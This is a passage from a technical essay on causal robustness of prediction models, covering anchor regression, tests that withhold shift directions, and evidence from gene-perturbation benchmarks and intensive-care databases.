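| X2 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
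| X3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |

An environment that moves X2 is worth more, even though X3 may have the larger effect. After that experiment, the 36 from X3 remains.

A single limit on the total length of the coefficients gives a less sensible ranking. Suppose X2 and X3 both have an anticipated strength of 100 and the vector of their coefficients has length at most 1. If an experiment shows that X2 has no effect, the coefficient of X3 can still be as large as 1, and the unavoidable risk is still 100. If the experiment shows a coefficient of 0.8 for X2, the coefficient of X3 can be at most 0.6, and the unavoidable risk from X3 is 36. Learning that one drug has no effect would then not reduce the unavoidable risk, which is another reason to limit each effect separately.

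The new environment doesn't have to move the inputs exactly along the missing direction. In the four-hospital example, where that direction was (1, 1, 0), adding a hospital that varied only X1 was enough. But for a shift of the same strength, raising X1 and X2 together gives a more precise estimate of β1 + β2.

The shift in the new environment must also be independent of the hidden confounders, which random assignment can ensure. If a training hospital can safely give a randomly chosen half of its patients one extra unit of the drug, the two halves serve as two environments. The outcome has a standard deviation of 2 within each half, so with 100 patients in each, the difference in mean outcome has a standard error of 0.28. That is easily small enough to distinguish a coefficient of 1 from −1. For a shift of 10, however, the prediction would have a standard error of 2.8, and reducing this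 to 0.28 would take 10,000 patients in each half.

Experimenters often can't set the inputs directly. *Targeted Sequential Indirect Experiment Design* (2024) gives the example of antibiotics, which have predictable effects on certain gut microbes but don't remove the confounding influence of diet and exercise. Its method starts from a specific question about the causal function and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the answer. It chooses each experiment to narrow the gap between the bounds as much as possible, within a fixed budget. This is useful when the budget allows too few experiments to identify the whole function.

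A robustness guarantee requires knowing how much the anticipated shift changes the outcome. An experiment that measures the effect of X1 more precisely may reduce the total uncertainty about the model, but it doesn't help predict the effect of a shift in X2.

The analyst can also use the bounds to decide when to stop recruiting patients. Suppose the trial with 100 patients in each half gives an estimate of 0.9 for the coefficient of X2. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 1.45, and the earlier limit of 1 narrows it to between 0.35 and 1. For a shift of strength 100, the best weight on X2 is now about 0.68, and X2 adds at most about 11 to the risk if the coefficient lies in that narrower interval. The hospital can then decide whether lowering this maximum further is worth the cost of more patients.

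## Testing a model on withheld directions

An analyst with data from many environments can simulate a shift in a new direction by setting aside every environment that moves the inputs in a chosen direction, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the environments set aside.

In the two-input example, suppose that some additional environments shift X2 by various amounts t, and that the analyst withholds all of them. Pooled least squares, with weights 1.25 and 1, then has a risk of

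0.81 + (1 − k)² t²

where k is the causal coefficient of X2. In model A the risk stays at 0.81 for every t, while in model B it is 4.81 at t = 1 and 400.81 at t = 10. If we plot the risk against t², we get a straight line whose slope is the squared gap between the predictor's weight and the causal coefficient.

The test has to include fairly strong shifts. At t = 0.1, model B's risk is 0.85, which is only about one standard error above 0.81 with 1,000 patients. The average signed error is more sensitive than the average squared error. For model B at t = 0.1, the average signed error is −0.2, about seven standard errors from zero.

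### Why leaving out one environment is usually not enough

A more common test leaves out one environment at a time. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests using this test to choose anchor regression's γ, taking the value with the lowest worst-case error among the left-out environments. This makes sense for γ, which only sets the strength of protection in covered directions. But a good score may be no evidence of robustness in uncovered directions.

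In the example with four hospitals and three inputs, hospitals A, B, C and D had means (0, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (1, −1, 2). If the analyst leaves out B, the difference between D and C is still (1, −1, 0), which is B's shift. Leaving out any other single hospital also leaves its shift covered by the remaining three, so all four tests measure error under covered shifts. To withhold the direction (1, −1, 0), the analyst has to remove both B and D and train on A and C.

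Hospitals differ at least slightly in almost every input, so withholding every hospital whose data shift in a given direction may leave none to train on. Gene experiments suit this test better because the experimenter chooses which gene to disturb.

### Gene knockouts

Kostin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on measurements of gene activity in single cells from a leukaemia cell line. They took 28 genes that are always active in undisturbed cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. For each input gene, the data also included cells in which experimenters had suppressed that gene, which the study calls a knockout.

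Each training set combined 10,691 undisturbed cells with 20 cells from one of the three knockouts. The test sets mixed other cells from the same knockout with cells from the two knockouts absent from training, which made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test cells.

With 0% unfamiliar knockouts, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors, as the theory predicts. At every other share tested, they did worse than least squares, and the worst-case robust predictor, which limits its reliance on uncovered directions, did best. Its advantage over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of unfamiliar knockouts. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment, wasn't among the best methods at 0%. It also did worse than the worst-case robust predictor when new directions were present.

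We can also use this ranking to compare anchor regression's gains with its losses, because the error on a mixed test set is a weighted average of the errors on its parts. If anchor regression beats least squares by a on the familiar knockout and loses by b on the unfamiliar ones, its net advantage is 0.67a − 0.33b when unfamiliar knockouts make up 33% of the test set. It was already behind at that share, so b must be more than twice a. In this experiment, protection against the familiar knockout therefore came with substantially larger errors than least squares when a different gene was knocked out.

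The error of the worst-case robust predictor also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger. Kostin and colleagues set the shift strength in its penalty to 50 and gave it no information about which directions might shift, so it probably put little weight on directions the training knockout did not cover. The error of such a predictor is stable only if the outcome itself hardly changes. The result therefore suggests that the unfamiliar knockouts changed the target genes much less than the correlations in undisturbed cells would imply.

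Of the real tests, this one matches the theory most closely, because the predictors are linear and the experimenters disturbed only the inputs, but the match is imperfect. A knockout can reduce a gene's natural variation as well as its average activity, whereas an additive shift can't reduce variation. Kostin and colleagues also varied the shift strength by selecting cells, starting with the 10% in which the suppressed gene was closest to its normal level. That selection depends partly on each cell's random variation, so the shift is no longer independent of the noise. Finally, "unseen" refers to which gene the experimenters suppressed, so if suppressing one gene also moves the other two inputs, the training data already covered part of the unseen shift.

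### New pairs of familiar genes

Much of the other evidence concerns a different task, in which a model receives a list of the disturbed genes and predicts the activity of thousands of genes. Unlike a hospital's predictor, it doesn't receive the new cases' inputs, which here would come from the new cells. In the latent shift model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, training covers a new list if that list is a linear combination of the training lists.

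They tested their model on two data sets, named after the biologists Norman and Wessels:

| | Norman | Wessels |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | about 88,600 leukaemia cells | about 22,800 immune cells |
| Perturbations | 236 | 185 |
| Of these, gene pairs | 131 | 158 |
| Genes measured per cell | about 8,200 | about 8,200 |

The training data contained all the single-gene perturbations and a quarter of the pairs. The researchers used another quarter of the pairs to choose settings and the remaining half for testing. They then repeated the procedure so that they tested every pair exactly once.

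Every test pair lies in the span of the training perturbations. For example, if training includes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the test pair (1, 1, 0) is their sum. The test therefore checks whether effects add up the way the model assumes, and it doesn't withhold any direction.

On the Norman data, the neural network that von Kügelgen and colleagues built on this assumption did better than three earlier deep-learning models, but was only about as good as a linear regression that adds up effects directly in the measurements. The Wessels results were similar, with smaller differences between methods. The researchers also obtained a practical ceiling by predicting half of the test cells from the other half, and all the methods were much further from it on the Wessels data than on the Norman data.

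Noise may explain why the extra flexibility didn't help, since measurements of single cells are very noisy. In simulations, the network clearly beat linear regression when there was little noise, but the two performed comparably at intermediate noise levels.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) found an even clearer advantage for simple methods. Using a version of the Norman data, they trained models on all 100 single genes and half of the 124 gene pairs, then tested them on the other half of the pairs. They tested seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on data from many cells. All seven had substantially higher errors than a baseline that added the two single-gene effects and ignored the training pairs.

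Additivity was a good approximation in these data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at 1,000 genes in each of the 124 pairs and detected a departure from additivity in 5,035 of the 124,000 cases, or about 4%. A more complex model would need to predict those departures to beat addition, but none of the deep-learning models identified them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from undisturbed cells.

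*Learning Perturbation-Specific Representations through Conditional Energy Prior for Cellular Response Prediction* (2026) withholds 39 of the 131 gene pairs in the Norman dataset and keeps all 105 single-gene perturbations in training. This split is explicitly meant to test how well a model combines known effects, separately from how well it extrapolates to genes with no perturbation data.

### Genes absent from training

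To withhold a gene completely, the analyst has to remove its single perturbation and every pair that contains it from the training data. *scDFM* (2026) uses this design and reports that the task is harder than predicting new pairs and that models differ more in their performance on it. One foundation model, scGPT, produced a ranking of changes in gene activity that was negatively correlated with the true ranking. *Beyond Independent Genes* (2026) also separates the two tasks, and its withheld set includes pairs in which both genes are new.

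In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in difficulty. They compared nine models, most of them neural networks, on new gene pairs from the Norman data, grouped by how many of the two genes occurred in training. For the genes whose activity changed most, they recorded how often a model predicted an increase when activity fell, or a decrease when it rose.

| Genes of the pair that occurred in training | Predictions in the wrong direction |
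|---|---|
| Both | 23% |
| One | 29% |
| Neither | 36% |

Guessing at random would give 50%, so the models did better than chance even on pairs of completely new genes, but their errors were over 50% more frequent than on pairs of familiar ones. Coverage in training didn't guarantee a good prediction either. When both genes were familiar, the models' lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true lists by less than 20% on average.

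Mao and colleagues counted a gene as familiar if it occurred in training either alone or in another pair, so their grouping doesn't quite test whether a new perturbation lies in the span of the training perturbations. Suppose training contains genes 1 and 2 only as a pair, (1, 1, 0), and gene 3 alone, (0, 0, 1). The new pair (1, 0, 1) contains two familiar genes but isn't a linear combination of the training perturbations, because the training data don't determine how much of the first pair's effect came from gene 1.

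A model can do better than chance on a new gene if perturbations have some effects in common. For example, many perturbations may slow a cell's growth and so move its measurements in a shared direction, which the training data cover. A model that has learned this common response will predict part of a new perturbation's effect correctly without having learned anything specific to the gene.

Comparisons with simple averages support this interpretation. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested deep-learning models on perturbations of single genes absent from training. Across three data sets, none of the models consistently beat a linear model or even the average of the training perturbations. In *Systema*, a benchmark with ten data sets from five cell lines, simple averages also performed comparably to established models on unseen perturbations. The average is the same for every new gene, so it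 can't contain any information about a particular one.

In the tests of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a linear model did consistently better when given descriptions of the genes based on perturbation experiments in another cell line. The new genes were absent from the training data for the target cell line, so the experiments in the other line supplied the missing information. The approach worked better for genes that behaved similarly in the two cell lines. It covers a new direction by adding data, but it assumes that the effect carries over between cell lines.

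What a benchmark result shows depends on what "unseen" excludes. In *StateXDiff* (2026), the withheld drugs are absent from the single-cell training data, but the model may still learn from outside records of how whole populations of cells responded to them. This is a realistic test for a laboratory that has such records, but it doesn't show how the model would perform on a drug nobody has tried on cells.

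### Distance, direction and the choice of score

Some benchmarks make the test harder by withholding cases that are unlike the training data. Mao and colleagues compared randomly withheld genes with genes whose protein sequences were unlike those in training. For the unusual genes, the overlap between the predicted and true lists of the 50 most affected genes was 23% lower. The mean squared error was also about 10% lower, which on its own would suggest that the task was easier. This is possibly because the unusual genes had weaker effects, and a small response leaves less room for a large error.

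This kind of distance is also only a rough guide to coverage. Two proteins with very different sequences may affect a cell in the same way, in which case knocking out one covers the direction of the other. Proteins with similar sequences may also have different effects. The analyst has to compare the shifts themselves to find out whether one is covered.

Another test by Mao and colleagues withheld drugs that shared no chemical core with any drug in training. In about 81% of cases, two models correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall, but their predicted responses were less than 30% as large as the real ones. That is a serious failure for a robustness guarantee, because if an outcome moves by 10 and a model predicts a move of 3 in the right direction, the remaining error of 7 is squared and adds 49 to the risk. A simpler additive model predicted responses of about the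 right overall size, but it predicted their direction no better than guessing.

The ranking of neural networks and linear models isn't settled, because different scores reward different things. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open, citing many benchmarks in which foundation models fail to beat linear baselines and newer ones that use other scores and find advantages for foundation models. A better average score on unseen genes would help biologists, but it wouldn't guarantee an accurate prediction for the next gene.

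### Anchor regression across hospitals

Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression on real intensive-care data from nine databases. They treated six as core and three as unusual: a children's hospital in China, a Chinese hospital's records of patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records. They tested on each core database after training on the other five, and on each unusual database after training on all six core databases.

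One task was to predict the logarithm of a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. Londschien and colleagues used linear anchor regression and a version based on boosted decision trees, which can represent nonlinear relations but lacks the linear method's guarantee. With a well-chosen γ, the boosted version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% for four of the databases and about 3% for the children's hospital. The linear version gained 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital and the one with suspected infections. Gains were small or absent on some other databases and tasks.

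Part of the error comes from variation that no model could predict, so a 1% reduction may not be negligible. Londschien and colleagues therefore also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. On several databases, the best anchor models roughly doubled this number. For the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were still enough to match the outside model, so that model was of limited value there despite the reduction in error.

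The study doesn't separate the part of each new hospital's shift that was covered by the old hospitals' shifts from the part that wasn't, but counting directions gives some idea. The models used between 100 and 200 inputs, while the means of six databases can differ in at most five directions and those of five databases in at most four. A new hospital's shift is very unlikely to lie entirely within those directions. The children's hospital looks especially unfamiliar, with an average log creatinine of −0.38, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 in the core databases. But even this isn't a clean test of a withheld direction, because one of the core databases includes newborns.

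If the additive model is roughly right, the gains suggest that the new shifts were at least partly covered, since the theorem gives no reason to expect an improvement from the uncovered part. But the gains could have other explanations, because the benefit in practice doesn't come only from the mechanism in the theorem. Anchor regression also helped when the researchers defined the environments by diagnosis codes. Hospitals assign these codes at the end of a stay, so they depend on what happened to the patient, which violates an assumption of the method. The best γ also depended on how strongly the researchers shrank the linear model's weights for other reasons.

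Leaving out one environment at a time can't show how much a new hospital will differ from a set of similar ones, even in the directions that set covers. When Londschien and colleagues chose γ by this method within the core databases, they typically got a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for another core database but too small for the three unusual ones.

### What carries over to neural networks

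Earlier research on adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to mislead it, produced similar results. Kostin and colleagues cite two 2019 papers, one by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh and the other by Daniel Kang and colleagues, as evidence that this training leaves a network about as robust as ordinary training does when the alterations at test time are of a different kind. Anchor regression similarly loses its advantage over least squares when the shifts are entirely new.

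This is only a resemblance, because the additive model rules out alterations that depend on the input's ordinary variation, and an attacker looks at each input before altering it. These networks are also nonlinear and usually assign inputs to categories, whereas anchor regression's theorem concerns the squared error of linear predictors. We cannot calculate a covered subspace S from the kinds of alteration in training and use it to certify a network.

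The latent shift theorem comes closer because it allows a nonlinear relation between the hidden state and the measurements. But it describes what unlimited data would determine if its assumptions were true. It doesn't certify a particular trained network, and it provides no support for networks that don't share its structure, such as scGPT.

The impossibility result applies to every predictor, including neural networks. Pretraining can help only by adding information that the training environments lack, such as perturbation data from another cell line. The poor scores on unseen genes are consistent with this result but don't prove it, and good scores wouldn't refute it.

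### What a passed test establishes

Suppose the analyst in the two-input example withholds an environment that shifts X2 by 2, then tests pooled least squares on 400 patients from it. The average error is zero, with a standard error of about 0.045. Dividing the margin of error by the size of the shift gives a 95% confidence interval for the causal coefficient of X2 of about 0.044 on either side of the predictor's weight of 1. If the relation is linear, a shift of 10 in X2 would then add at most about 0.2 to the risk. Model B, under which that shift would have added 400, is no longer compatible with the data.

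This is a real gain, but only for X2. Suppose no environment, including the withheld one, has ever shifted a third input, X3. The construction behind model B also works for X3, and the resulting model fits the training and test data exactly as well as the old one. If X2 is a laboratory value and X3 is a drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients, passing the test on X2 isn't even weak evidence that X3 is free of confounding.

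The analyst also has to avoid using the test for anything else. If they try ten predictors and keep the one with the lowest error in the withheld environment, that environment has become part of the training data, and an unbiased test requires withholding another direction. Most analysts will also want to add the withheld environments to the training set after the test. The only directions the final predictor's training doesn't cover are then those in which none of the available data vary, so those data can't be used to test it there.

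Passing many such tests can support a claim about a new direction if we assume that it resembles the tested ones. Suppose a hospital group withholds 20 drugs in turn, and its method passes every time. If the next drug is in effect a random draw from the same population as those 20, and the tests are independent, the group can be 95% confident that the method fails for fewer than 14% of such drugs. That may be enough for some decisions. But hospitals often adopt a drug because it works differently from the ones they already have, and the 14% bound is not justified for such a drug because it can't be treated as a random draw from the same population.
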